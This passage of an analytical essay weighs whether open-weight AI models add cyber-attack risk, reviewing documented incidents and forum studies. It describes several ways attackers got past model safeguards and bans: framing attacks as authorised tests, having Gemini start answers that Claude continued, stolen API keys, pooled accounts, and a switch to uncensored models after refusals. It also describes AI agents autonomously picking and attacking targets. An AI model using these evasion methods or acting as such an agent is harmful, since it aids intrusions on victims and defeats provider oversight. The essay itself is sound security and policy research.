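The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes how state hackers linked to China, Iran and North Korea used Google's closed Gemini models in late 2025. An Iranian group used Gemini to find official email addresses and invent believable reasons for contacting people. A North Korean group used it to research defence companies and their job roles so that it could pose as a recruiter. A Chinese group had Gemini analyse possible weaknesses in particular American targets. Google disabled the accounts and other assets involved.

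The damage from these attacks is hard to establish. In one case, an unidentified group used Gemini to look for email addresses and soon afterwards sent phishing messages to all the accounts it had looked up, but Google doesn't say how many people fell for them. Google also wrote that it had not yet seen state hackers gain "breakthrough capabilities" from AI. Ilia Kolochenko, who runs the security company ImmuniWeb, still thought Google's report oversold the threat. In SiliconANGLE's *Google warns attackers are wiring AI directly into live cyberattacks* (2026), he called the report poorly orchestrated publicity for Google's AI and argued that AI speeds up only some simple processes.

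The next edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, from May, describes a more serious case. Criminals had a zero-day exploit, a working attack on a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. It bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular system administration tool, although the attacker needed a valid password first. The criminals planned to use it on a large scale. Google told the makers, who issued a patch, and thinks its discovery may have prevented the attack. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the criminals' own mistakes had probably hindered them too.

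Google had "high confidence" that the criminals had used an AI model to find the flaw and write the exploit. It did not name the model, but believed it wasn't Gemini. The evidence was the code's textbook formatting, its many explanatory comments and a severity score that the model had apparently made up. Clues like these can suggest that a language model wrote the code, but they don't show whether the model was open or closed. The exploit is therefore evidence of what AI can do for criminals, but it doesn't show which kind of model they prefer.

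### What follows for open weights

These cases strongly suggest that AI gives attackers some advantage. The OALABS logs are the best evidence because they show both what the hacker typed and what Claude did in response. The advantage seems to be mostly saved labour. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that none of the cyber operations it described relied on a technique new to defenders. But the attackers could handle many victims at once, and some breaches took only two or three hours. The advantage here is over having no AI at all, so these cases don't show how much harm open-weight models add.

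The extortionist, the Mexican hacker and the young man in Addis Ababa all used closed models to break into organisations, so attackers who use open-weight models might often have succeeded with closed ones instead. The more often that is true, the less of the harm done with open-weight models is due to their openness.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, writes that the OALABS hacker met very little resistance from supposedly safer models and could now do the same work with an open-weight model on his own machine. Checking the second claim would require capability tests. Uren concludes that trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should concentrate on making computer systems more secure.

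More security would help whichever models attackers use. In this case one attacker breached 14 companies, but the case doesn't show how many others gave up after a refusal or a ban, because attackers who give up seldom leave breaches to investigate. It is therefore not evidence that preventing misuse is hopeless. If an open-weight model could now do the same work, bans would also be less useful, because a banned attacker could continue with that model.

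The usual reply to arguments like Uren's is that a closed provider can at least find the user, ban the account, warn the victims and publish what it learned. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, covering only those with enough detail to study. No developer could produce such a list for a model that people run on their own machines. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher on Anthropic's own scale rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain part of the rise. The scale measures how worrying an account's activity was, so an account could score highly without a known victim. The data also don't show how many malicious accounts Anthropic missed.

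The reply is strongest on bans, because a developer can't ban someone who has already downloaded the weights. It is weaker on investigation, because people other than the developer can still find evidence. The OALABS researchers got their logs from a server's disk, and an agent running an open-weight model might well have left similar logs there.

Bans also have limits. Google's May report describes Chinese-linked groups that tried to register accounts automatically or pooled accounts from several AI companies, so that losing one would matter less. Other attackers use stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model at the customer's expense, so the attack seems to the provider to come from an honest customer. Some attackers change models. Cisco Talos watched one switch from a model that refused to an uncensored one that complied. People usually make uncensored models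 by removing the refusals from open-weight ones, so this is the kind of switch that advocates of closed access worry about.

### How early the detection came

How much a ban helps depends on when it comes. The table lists the cases above along with several more from Anthropic's reports in which the timing is fairly clear.

| Case | Who noticed | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| North Korean hackers' accounts, October 2024 | Anthropic, automatically | no prompts sent |
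| Fake news sites run by a French advertising agency, from 2025 | Anthropic | at least 8,913 articles published, few real readers |
| Zero-day exploit, 2026 | Google, by studying the attackers | exploit built, mass attack apparently still to come |
| Chinese espionage, September 2025 | Anthropic | a handful of about 30 targets breached |
| Extortion campaign, 2025 | Anthropic's investigators | at least 17 organisations potentially affected |
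| Chinese campaign in Vietnam, reported in August 2025 | Anthropic's investigators | nine months of activity, with telecoms companies and government databases apparently breached |
| Activist hacker in Europe, spring 2026 | Anthropic | at least 14 of 42 targets breached |
| OALABS case, 2026 | the owner of a hijacked server | at least 14 companies breached |

The North Korean case is the clearest success. The hackers created four accounts in one day. Anthropic's systems banned two of them immediately, and the hackers abandoned the others without sending a prompt. But the campaign they belonged to continued. By August 2025 it had compromised more than 140 victims worldwide, according to outside research that Anthropic cites. Being kept off Claude may have made the hackers' work slower or worse, but they evidently had other ways to attack people. It isn't known whether these included another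 AI model.

Anthropic also stopped the fake news sites before they gained a real audience. How much harm this prevented is hard to know, since Anthropic found that most influence operations of this sort attracted little genuine interest. Google may have prevented much more harm by finding the zero-day exploit. But it found the exploit by studying the criminals and their code, which it could also have done if they had used a downloaded model, so the case doesn't count in favour of closed access.

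Anthropic detected the espionage campaign partway through, then spent ten days banning accounts as it found them and warning the affected organisations. This may well have protected some of the roughly 25 targets that the group had not breached, though some of them might have withstood the attack anyway. A ban could do less for the targets already breached. Anthropic found signs that the group had passed its access to their networks on to other teams, who could go on spying without Claude.

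In the other cases in the table, detection came too late to prevent serious harm, although it may have spared later victims. The activist hacker's campaign, for example, was detected late because it ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys, with its requests mixed in with those of the keys' real owners. The hacker took data that included the political opinions in about 140,000 records.

Refusals can limit harm sooner than bans, because they come before the attacker has the answer. Google describes a Chinese group that used Gemini several days a week to fix code and do research. Gemini refused the group's requests that broke Google's rules. This was only a partial success, because the group still got a good deal of ordinary help.

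Closed access seems to have worked best for the models that Anthropic guarded most closely. One Russian-speaking criminal group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. Anthropic also found no malicious cyber operations that used Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, and points to their additional safeguards. This is weaker evidence than the failed break-in because Anthropic may have missed some misuse. A developer that publishes its weights gives up both restricted access and such safeguards.

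## Reported attacks that used open-weight models

Investigators have also described attacks in which the model was open-weight, or seemed to be. Such a case is evidence of the marginal risk of open weights only if it answers four questions:

1. How did investigators identify the model?
2. What did the model contribute to the attack?
3. Could a closed model or an ordinary script have done the same work?
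4. Did the attacker gain something that only open weights offer, such as running the model unobserved or without an account?

The last two questions are separate because a closed model might write the same code as an open-weight one, but the closed model's developer could be monitoring its use.

### A model inside the victim's own cloud

SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that Google saw signs of someone deploying open-weight models inside cloud systems that hackers had already broken into, and that it suspects UNC6508. The finding comes from the September 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's threat tracker. UNC6508 is Google's label for a China-linked espionage group that has targeted academic, medical and military research institutions in North America.

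This is close to what critics of open release fear. The hackers got free computing power, and no AI company could read their prompts, refuse their requests or close their account. They could not have installed a closed model, because they would not have had its weights. Hackers can steal a victim's access to a closed model, but the provider still receives every prompt.

Running a model this way leaves traces. Ticong (2026) explains in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* that detection depends more on the victim's own cloud security. She advises looking for sudden use of graphics processors or unexplained costs. Research institutions already use a lot of computing power, so they may not notice the increase.

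Neither SiliconANGLE nor Ticong names a model, explains what the models did, or describes a theft that one made possible. UNC6508 was already dangerous without them. Google traced the group's attacks back to 2023. In one, the group installed its own malware, which collected passwords and survived software upgrades, and some of its intrusions went unnoticed for more than a year. Gizmodo quotes Google as writing that the group "continues to research how to set up and use AI tools", which suggests that it was still learning. If the group wanted a model to sort stolen documents, for example, a closed model would probably have worked at least as well. The advantage of an open-weight model would then have been secrecy, and the extra harm would depend on how likely a closed model's provider was to notice the misuse.

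### DeepSeek as an attack agent

Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a much better documented case. A Chinese-speaking attacker in Zhuhai used a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its main models. The model ran through Hermes Agent, an open-source program that lets a language model operate a computer, and the attacker sent it orders over Telegram. While carrying out one order, the agent started a file server in the attacker's home directory, which exposed the whole operation to the internet, including session logs, attack scripts and lists of targets. Unit 42 identified the model from these files, so there is little doubt about which model the attacker used.

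In a logged session from May 2026, the agent worked through several steps after being given one initial task. It chose a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, downloaded public attack code and scanned 84 installations. One looked vulnerable, but the attack failed because the target lacked a setting that the code relied on. The agent dropped Langflow as not worth more effort, compared ten other product families and chose n8n, a program for automating office tasks. It found 25,209 n8n systems in China, sampled about 100 and probed roughly 40. Three ran vulnerable versions, but the attack required a form that anyone could fill in without logging in, and the agent never found one.

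The attacker broke into other systems by hand, using ordinary scanning scripts and known flaws to take data from three organisations and run commands on 11 servers. These were the only successful attacks Unit 42 confirmed, among attempts on more than 460 targets.

Unit 42 still wrote that AI had let the attacker dramatically increase the speed and scale of their campaigns, and that the agent had done "hundreds of hours of manual targeting analysis in mere minutes". That seems overstated for a sample of about 100 addresses, since a script can also check version numbers. A simple script could not have read the result of each failure and chosen a new line of attack, but a capable closed model could have, if it had not refused.

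The attacker had set up two closed tools, Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and connected to both through a proxy service to make the traffic harder to trace. The recovered Claude sessions contained little more than connection tests. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had blocked requests that broke its rules, and that after further attempts its systems had disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign. Unit 42 concluded that such controls had probably led the attacker to choose DeepSeek, the most permissive option.

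If that is right, a closed provider refused an attacker who then found a model elsewhere that was less likely to refuse, which is the kind of evidence the 2024 debate lacked. But the same report describes the attacker's light use of Western tools as consistent with comparing products, and it does not establish that the refusals came before the switch to DeepSeek. Codex may also have helped with the attacks that worked. The attacker had given it full access to the directories where they developed their attack code, and Unit 42 considered the overlap with the successful campaigns notable. The chat logs that could confirm this were not on the server.

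### Why a hosted model is an intermediate case

The Zhuhai attacker's agent sent its requests to DeepSeek's own API, as it would have with a closed model, so the attacker did not need to download the weights.

People can run an open-weight model on their own machines, or use it through its developer's service or another company that hosts it. Any company that hosts the model can monitor and ban users, as a closed provider can. If DeepSeek had kept its weights private and sold the same service with the same rules, this attacker could still have done everything recorded in the logs. The case is therefore better evidence about permissive services than about open weights.

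A ban from a hosted open-weight model is still less disruptive to an attacker than a ban from a closed one. The attacker can move to another host or run a private copy, and keep the prompts and tools that already work with the model. They lose some time and may have to pay for hardware. After a ban from a closed model, they have to find another way in or adapt their tools to a different model.

A host must also be willing to look for misuse. Lee (2026), in *Dark models*, argues that attacks with Chinese AI are harder to trace and stop because the companies behind it, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, do not report criminal use of their products. These companies may still close accounts, but without such reports, outsiders learn about these cases mostly when an attacker makes a mistake.

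The malware LAMEHUG depended on a host in a different way. Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described it in July 2025, after attackers emailed it to Ukrainian officials. CERT-UA linked it, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence. The program sent built-in task descriptions to Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight programming model from the Chinese company Alibaba, through a service run by Hugging Face, and then ran the commands that came back. The model was easy to identify because its name was in the program's code.

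Qwen added little to the attack. The commands it generated gathered information about the computer and copied documents, which a few fixed lines of script could have done. Newly generated commands may be a little harder for security software to recognise, but generating them made LAMEHUG dependent on Hugging Face, which could disable the access keys that the malware used. A closed model would probably have worked too, since a request to list files or copy documents looks like routine office work. Hugging Face could offer Qwen only because Alibaba had published the weights, so the open release gave the attackers an extra supplier. It did not give them privacy, because they still sent their requests to an outside company.

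In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group described the use of AI-enabled malware in live operations as "a new operational phase of AI abuse". LAMEHUG was new, but it isn't clear that it stole anything older malware would have missed.

A campaign against FortiGate firewalls in early 2026 did much more damage, but DeepSeek was only one of the models involved. Amazon's threat-intelligence team reported that a Russian-speaking attacker got into more than 600 of the firewalls in over 55 countries within about five weeks. Amazon thought the attacker had limited skills and used commercial AI services to work on a scale that would once have needed a larger team. Files on a server the attacker left exposed indicated that DeepSeek helped plan attacks and Claude helped assess targets and carry out the attacks.

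The attacker doesn't seem to have used DeepSeek only for tasks that Claude refused, because the tasks Claude did look at least as harmful. The attacker got into the firewalls by guessing weak passwords on login pages exposed to the internet, which scripts have done for decades. AI probably helped more with what came after the break-in. We can't attribute any of the damage to open weights without knowing which victims would have escaped if the attacker had had only Claude.

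### Attacks that run on other people's models

Some attackers look for AI servers that the owners have left open to the internet, and use those instead of paying for a model or installing one. Security researchers call this LLMjacking. The cloud-security company Sysdig coined the term in 2024 for the use of stolen cloud credentials to run AI models at the victim's expense.

*Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes a case that the security company Symantec caught with a honeypot, a decoy that imitated an unprotected AI service. The operators of an attack tool mistook the decoy for a real model and sent it their full instructions. The model was to search for new targets, steal databases and passwords, and install software that mines cryptocurrency, for up to 100,000 steps without human approval.

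This case should not be counted as an attack with an open-weight model. The tool looked for servers on which people run their own models, which are normally open-weight, but it also looked for gateways to companies' paid accounts with commercial providers. A single scanner can find both because most AI tools share the same interface. The instructions included a jailbreak meant to make a commercial model cooperate. Symantec's decoy carried out none of the instructions, so the capture shows what the operators wanted a model to do, but not whether any model had done it for them, or which one.

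Sysdig's own case, from June 2026, contains better clues. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes someone who connected an attack tool to an exposed server running Ollama, a popular program for using open-weight models on one's own hardware. The tool requested at least seven models by name. Three were closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The others were small open-weight models from Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen, and a larger Llama model modified to remove its refusals.

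Clark concludes that the operator had pointed the tool at a free server instead of a paid service. That would be an instance of substitution, with cost as the motive. The operator's first probes included a request for a Llama model without refusals, which suggests that the operator may also have wanted to avoid safeguards. Over several hours, the tool gained stages that extracted passwords and chose files to read. Yet all of its targets were private practice systems, and Clark allows that the tool might have a legitimate use, although taking someone else's computing power is illegal. There was no known victim whose losses could count towards marginal risk.

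Zenity Labs caught three more operators with decoys in spring 2026. One sent a 140,000-character prompt that directed an autonomous hacking agent at a French auction site, but the decoy blocked the attempt. Another loaded a set of 150 attack tools without giving a target. The third used OpenAI's Codex program with instructions that forbade ethical disclaimers. Codex normally works with OpenAI's models, but this operator had connected it to somebody else's server, which might have passed its requests to any model. Investigators therefore can't determine which model an attacker used from the name of the attacker's software.

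Hijacked servers are nevertheless a plausible way for open weights to add harm. Clark cites a count of roughly 175,000 exposed Ollama servers in more than 130 countries, which exist because honest people downloaded open-weight models and set them up carelessly. An attacker who finds one needs no account or expensive hardware, and the owner may not be monitoring it. Stolen keys to closed models offer some of the same benefits, but the provider can still see the requests and cancel the key.

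The attackers can't rely on secrecy, though, because they can't easily tell a real server from a decoy, and the tools that Sysdig and Zenity Labs caught sent their full instructions with every request. Someone who runs a private copy of the model avoids the risk of sending those instructions to a decoy.

### Reports that are easy to miscount

In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found PromptLock, which it called the first known AI-powered ransomware. The program used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to write scripts that could search a victim's files, copy them and encrypt them. It appeared to be a clear example of what open weights make possible, because the model ran through Ollama and the operator would not need an account with an AI company.

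NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection* explains that researchers at the university's engineering school built PromptLock as a proof of concept, and that ESET at first mistook it for an active threat. ESET's announcement had acknowledged that the program might be a prototype or unfinished, but a headline about the first AI ransomware reaches more people than such a caveat.

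ESET had identified the model correctly but was wrong about the attack, which had never happened. A false case like this can matter a lot when there are few real ones. In the earlier invented example, where investigators detected 5% of attacks, finding exactly one case raised the probability of 20 attacks from 50% to 80%. If that case turns out to be a university experiment, the probability should fall to 28%, the same as if investigators had found no cases.

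Other reports describe real attacks without establishing which model was used. Lee recounts an intrusion into Taiwanese government systems in July 2026, in which up to eight AI agents worked over four days, compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The attackers built their tool from two open-source agent frameworks, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, but such frameworks can also run closed models. Dream, the Israeli company that investigated, could not determine which model the attackers used. They got past the model's safeguards by calling the attack an authorised test, but the safeguards don't show that the model was closed, because open-weight models are usually trained to refuse harmful requests too.

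A month later, Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reported a finding by the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI to do routine tasks and develop malware. TeamT5 could not always tell which model the groups used, but it found that DeepSeek was popular with hackers in China because it performed well and they could customise it. The firm's chief analyst called DeepSeek "relatively powerful with very low cyber guardrails".

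The doubling could be important if AI caused it, but a before-and-after comparison can't show that it did. The groups may also have hired more people or received orders to attack more often. Even if AI was the cause, some of the increase may have come from closed models. The remark about customising is more useful, because a closed provider decides what its customers may change. If a group had trained DeepSeek for hacking, and the trained version broke into systems when closed models had failed or refused, that would be direct evidence of marginal risk.

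Readers can also easily mistake several articles about one finding for separate findings. SiliconANGLE, Ticong and Gizmodo all wrote about UNC6508, but each relied on Google's report.

### Which cases come close

The table applies the four questions to the main cases.

| Case | How investigators identified the model | What it contributed | Could a closed model or script have done it? | Advantage from open weights |
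|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNC6508, 2026 | Google observed open-weight models in breached clouds; no model named | unknown | unknown | secrecy from AI providers, on stolen computing power |
| Zhuhai attacker, 2026 | exposed logs | chose targets and tried attacks, all of which failed | a closed model could, but OpenAI refused some requests | none needed; used DeepSeek's API |
| LAMEHUG, 2025 | name in the malware's code | simple commands for collecting files | yes, either | one more supplier |
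| FortiGate, 2026 | files on an exposed server | help with planning | probably, since Claude did similar work | none shown |
| Symantec's decoy, 2026 | not identified | nothing on the decoy | unknown | possible use of unguarded servers |
| Sysdig's server, 2026 | names in the tool's requests | development of an attack tool | probably, at a price | free use without an account |
| PromptLock, 2025 | name in the program's code | no attack took place | does not apply | could run without an account |

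None of these cases establishes that open weights added harm. UNC6508 comes closest with respect to secrecy, because the hackers appear to have done something that is impossible without downloadable weights. The case makes it somewhat more likely that capable attackers value running a model where a provider can't monitor it. It remains unknown whether the model helped them steal anything and whether a closed provider would have stopped them.

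Of the reported attacks, the Zhuhai case comes closest to showing an attacker substituting an open-weight model for a closed one. Unit 42 found that an open-weight model had complied, OpenAI confirmed that it had refused requests, and the attacker had real victims. But the agent running DeepSeek failed to break in anywhere, and the attacker carried out the confirmed break-ins manually, possibly with help from a closed model. For the case to show marginal risk, the logs would have to show that a closed model refused a task, that a private copy of an open-weight model completed it, and that a break-in depended on the result.

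## Why most known cases involve closed models

In most of the best-documented attacks, the attackers used closed models such as Claude. They may have preferred closed models, or attacks with closed models may simply come to light more often. The number of published cases reflects both:

*reported closed cases ÷ reported open cases = (attacks with closed models ÷ attacks with open-weight models) × (chance of discovering a closed case ÷ chance of discovering an open one)*

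An attack counts as discovered here only if investigators also find out which model the attacker used. Suppose they have published 30 attacks with closed models and 3 with open-weight ones. If attacks with closed models were twice as likely to be discovered, attackers used closed models five times as often as open-weight ones. If they were ten times as likely, attackers used both equally often. If they were 30 times as likely, attackers used open-weight models three times as often, even though most published cases involve closed models.

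### What a developer can see

The developer of a closed model has records of prompts and accounts, but it can still miss an attack. In September 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group found samples of a malicious program it calls HONESTCUE, which prompts Gemini for code and uses that code to download and run more malware. Google thought the prompt would probably not look malicious to anyone who didn't know malware had sent it.

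The developer of an open-weight model has no such records when people run their own copies. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese company Z.AI, acknowledges that developers therefore can't trace misuse, but suggests watching for indirect signals, such as in modified versions that people host publicly. It also suggests inferring how people misuse downloaded models from how they misuse comparable closed ones. This may help a developer prepare for new kinds of misuse, but it can't show which kind of model attackers prefer, because the inference assumes attackers use both in similar ways.

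*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reviews technical ways of tracing models. One is a watermark, a hidden pattern that software can detect. Some watermarks depend on the program that picks each word of the model's output, and a user can replace that program. Others are part of the weights, but common changes such as compressing or fine-tuning the model can make them undetectable. Researchers can also compare two sets of weights to see whether one model descends from the other. This might help police who have seized a laptop, but an investigator who has only a phishing email has no weights to compare. The paper also found no mention of any tracing technique in the technical reports of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025.

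Investigators therefore detect the use of open-weight models mostly through attackers' mistakes, such as the exposed server in Zhuhai, or through malware that contains the model's name. They can detect the use of closed models in the same ways, as they did with the OALABS working directory, so a fairer comparison includes only the cases that AI companies did not find in their own records. Attackers used closed models in two of five such cases (OALABS and the Mexican government breaches), open-weight models in two (Zhuhai and LAMEHUG), and both kinds in one (the FortiGate campaign).

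The split among these five cases is much more even than in the record as a whole, but five cases are far too few to estimate a ratio, and they probably overrepresent careless attackers. They also provide little evidence about private copies, since the Zhuhai attacker and LAMEHUG both sent their prompts to an outside company.

### A "self-hosted" AI that ran on Gemini

There is also good evidence that attackers preferred closed models, at least for a time. Much of it concerns a chatbot called Xanthorox. Its creator announced it on Telegram in October 2024 and began advertising it on darknet forums in February 2025. The creator described it as a tool for ethical hacking and security research, but offered to write malware with it. A subscription cost $300 a month, payable only in cryptocurrency.

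Advertising for Xanthorox promised a "bespoke, privacy preserving self-hosted AI", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*. But Google found that it ran on several commercial products, including Gemini. It also used open-source tools such as Crush and Hexstrike AI, according to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*. These programs connect a model to other software, so using them doesn't mean the model was open-weight.

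Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo, researchers at the security company Trend Micro, describe their own tests of the product in *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*. They asked it for a program that runs hidden malicious code and another that disguises JavaScript, and both worked well. But Xanthorox couldn't search the internet and had no information about fairly recent software flaws. It also readily revealed its standing instructions to ignore all guidelines and act as a flirtatious woman.

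The researchers wondered why anyone would jailbreak a model they supposedly controlled when free models without refusals were easy to download. Several of Xanthorox's responses identified it as a Gemini Pro model. A chatbot's description of itself is weak evidence, but Google confirmed to the researchers that Xanthorox had been accessing its models.

Sancho and colleagues conclude that locally hosted models still could not match those of the major providers, so criminal developers had little choice but to jailbreak commercial ones. They also suspect that Xanthorox lacked internet access because its operator feared attracting Google's attention. If so, the operator accepted a worse product and risked a ban in order to use Gemini, which is strong evidence that the operator thought the available open-weight models were not good enough.

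The customers may have had different priorities, since they were paying for an AI that no large company could monitor and may have believed they were getting one. Their subscriptions are evidence of demand for privacy, which a downloaded model could have given them.

The case also came to light partly because the model was closed. Google could confirm the researchers' suspicion because Xanthorox's requests had gone to Google. If a competing product had really run on its seller's own machines, no AI company would have received its requests, so none could have confirmed a similar suspicion.

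The sellers of another criminal chatbot did disclose that they used an open-weight model. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes a 2024 forum post by people who said they had developed it. They wrote that it ran on GPT-J 6B, a small open-weight model from 2021, and that anyone could get the same or better results by jailbreaking ChatGPT, a closed model.

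### What forum users prefer

Criminals' own discussions are useful here because researchers can study them without an AI company's help. Hughes and colleagues searched a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They selected 97,895 threads started between November 2022 and December 2025 that seemed relevant to AI, and analysed 3,203 of them closely. They later extended the collection to July 2026, bringing it to 175,290 threads, and studied another 575.

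Researchers found much curiosity about chatbots made for crime but no significant evidence that beginners had succeeded with them. Most people who found AI useful used mainstream products, often for ordinary programming. From late 2024, forum users complained that jailbreaks for these products were hard to find and usually stopped working within days. Some began sharing jailbreaks for open-weight models that they could run offline. These jailbreaks keep working because the developer can't change a downloaded copy. But the open-weight models were slower, needed a lot of computing power and gave much worse results.

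This is direct evidence of substitution. Better safeguards on closed models pushed some people towards open-weight ones, though those models' lower quality limited how much these people gained. The study doesn't show how many people switched, or whether any of them went on to commit a crime they would have given up on without an open-weight model.

Hughes and colleagues report that Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) found similar results in a study of 160 forum threads. Forum users mostly tried to adopt or jailbreak mainstream AI tools, and few succeeded with custom-made criminal ones.

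Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, looked specifically for open-weight models that lack safeguards. They collected 16,106 listings from three underground forums and found only 32 that involved such models. Twenty of these advertised applications, and most of the others contained instructions for building one. The low number fits the view that criminals had little interest in open-weight models, but the researchers searched for models by name, so they would have missed a seller who offered only a "private AI".

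Open-weight models were much more common in another part of the same study. The researchers identified the underlying models of 65 web applications that seemed to offer uncensored chat, and 52 of the applications used at least one open-weight model without safeguards. Most of the 52 offered sexual role-play, while only ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. About 71% also let users choose closed models or models with safeguards. Because the researchers had looked for uncensored services, these figures can't show which models criminals in general prefer. They suggest that the preference depends on the purpose, since a mediocre model may be good enough for a sexual conversation but a hacker needs code that works.

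The forum studies also miss people who keep quiet. Hughes and colleagues studied forums that anyone could join, so they learned little about invitation-only groups or state hackers. They argue that if criminals had found something really useful, others would have started selling tools or guides based on it. This is plausible for techniques that criminals can profit from selling, but a group that has found a good way to break into banks has more reason to keep it secret.

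### Did GLM-5.2 change this?

Most of this evidence dates from when the best open-weight models were clearly worse than the best closed ones. In June 2026, Z.AI released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* described it as a rival to leading American models at roughly half the running cost.

Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could jailbreak GLM-5.2. Some had got the model to explain how to bypass its own limits. Others only had to claim they wanted to protect their company from password-guessing attacks. Roye Bass, an analyst at the security company Halcyon, said that criminals who had been buying malicious chatbots or stolen API keys could now build their own tools with GLM-5.2. Future sellers of products like Xanthorox might therefore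 be able to use GLM-5.2 instead of Gemini.

The forum posts are evidence of interest in the model but not of attacks with it. The discussion of jailbreaks also suggests that the posters were using GLM-5.2 with its trained refusals still in place, perhaps through a hosted service. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* expects the risk of misuse to be concentrated among well-resourced attackers because running the largest open-weight models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. Attackers with fewer resources can use a hosting company, but it may keep records of what they do. Baker also cautioned that much of the malware and attack code AI had produced so far was not very good.

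Hughes and colleagues found that forum users began adopting Claude, a closed model, on a large scale in January 2026, mainly for general programming. Some worked hard to get around its safeguards. One described having a weaker Gemini model start an answer and Claude continue it, so that Claude would build on an answer that was not a refusal.

These findings don't show whether people were moving from Claude to GLM-5.2. The forum data end on 10 July 2026, only weeks after GLM-5.2 came out. The researchers also searched with English terms and the names of closed products, so they may have missed Russian threads about GLM. Their counts of product mentions over time included ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini but no open-weight models such as Llama, DeepSeek or Qwen. The counts show that interest in Claude grew, but not whether interest in open-weight models grew faster.

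The case that attackers really preferred closed models is therefore good up to the end of 2025 and much weaker after June 2026. Google later reported open-weight models inside hacked cloud systems, which suggests that some state hackers had become interested in them too.

### What each kind of source misses

The table compares the main sources of evidence about which models attackers use.

| Source | Depends on the AI provider? | What it misses | Models it tends to reveal |
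|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's logs | yes | misuse that looks innocent; work done with other models | closed |
| Investigation of the victim's systems | no | most prompts, which the attacker sends from elsewhere | often neither |
| Files from attackers' machines | no | careful attackers | both |
| Court records | partly, since police can ask for account records | attackers whom nobody catches; technical details that don't affect the verdict | both, but closed ones more easily |
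| Forum posts | no | private groups and people who keep quiet | whatever people like to discuss |
| Download counts | no | what people do with the model | open-weight |

Files from attackers' machines are probably the best of these sources for comparing models, because they can contain both a downloaded model and records of a closed model's use. Court records could be nearly as good when police have seized a suspect's devices. But cases take years, and a prosecutor can prove fraud without establishing which model wrote the emails.

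Download counts are easy to mistake for evidence of widespread misuse. Lin and colleagues identified 11,598 models without adequate safeguards on Hugging Face, 25 of which had more than a million downloads each. One of those, with over 19 million downloads, was Mistral-7B-v0.1, a general-purpose model listed because it has no built-in moderation. About three-quarters of the 11,598 models were compressed versions of other models. Only 413 had descriptions that mentioned offensive cybersecurity, which is also a legitimate profession. An attacker needs to download a model only once, so even an accurate download count would not show how many attacks followed.

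### What the publishers have to gain

Companies that sell access to closed models have reasons both to disclose misuse and to hide it. Announcing that it has banned hackers lets a company advertise its monitoring, but also reveals that criminals like its product. It is hard to know which motive is stronger. Commercial concerns can also influence what a company emphasises. The first threat discussed in Google Threat Intelligence Group's February 2026 report was people copying Gemini by training other models on its answers. One such campaign used more than 100,000 prompts. Google acknowledged that this copying does not usually put ordinary users at risk.

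Security companies benefit when customers worry about attacks, whichever kind of model is involved. Sancho and colleagues mention that Trend Micro sells a filter that detects malicious prompts and answers, and the experts who warned Axios about GLM-5.2 work for security companies. The companies' evidence may still be sound. Google's confirmation makes the Xanthorox finding much more credible, but the claims about GLM-5.2 rest mainly on screenshots and expert opinion. Hughes and colleagues have no product to sell, and other academics can apply for access to their data and check their interpretation.

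Z.AI makes the GLM models and has an interest in persuading governments that open release is manageable. The framework it wrote with Concordia AI lists many benefits of openness but also acknowledges that developers can't trace misuse. This acknowledgment is more credible because it goes against the company's interest. Z.AI could publish reports of the misuse it sees on its own hosted service. They would leave out copies that people run privately, but they would reduce the imbalance in the record.

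### What incident reports would need to record

For the ratio of closed to open cases to mean something, each report would have to state:

1. which model the attacker used and how investigators identified it, or that they could not;
2. whether the model ran on its developer's service, another company's service, a hijacked server or the attacker's own machine;
3. how the attack came to light;
4. which other models the attacker had tried, and whether a refusal or ban came before the switch.

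Investigators would also have to publish how many attacks they had checked for signs of AI use without finding any. Otherwise nobody could tell whether AI use is rare or just rarely looked for.

With this information, researchers could estimate how many attacks the providers miss. Suppose investigators working without the providers' help find 50 attacks that used closed models, and the providers had already noticed 10 of them. This suggests that providers notice about one in five. If they have noticed 200 attacks in total, the true number is around 1,000. The true number would be higher if both groups catch careless attackers more easily, because their lists would then overlap more than by chance.

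No provider has a list of attacks that use private copies of open-weight models, so researchers would have to compare two other sources, such as devices that police seize and servers that attackers accidentally leave exposed.

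## Tests of what open-weight models can do
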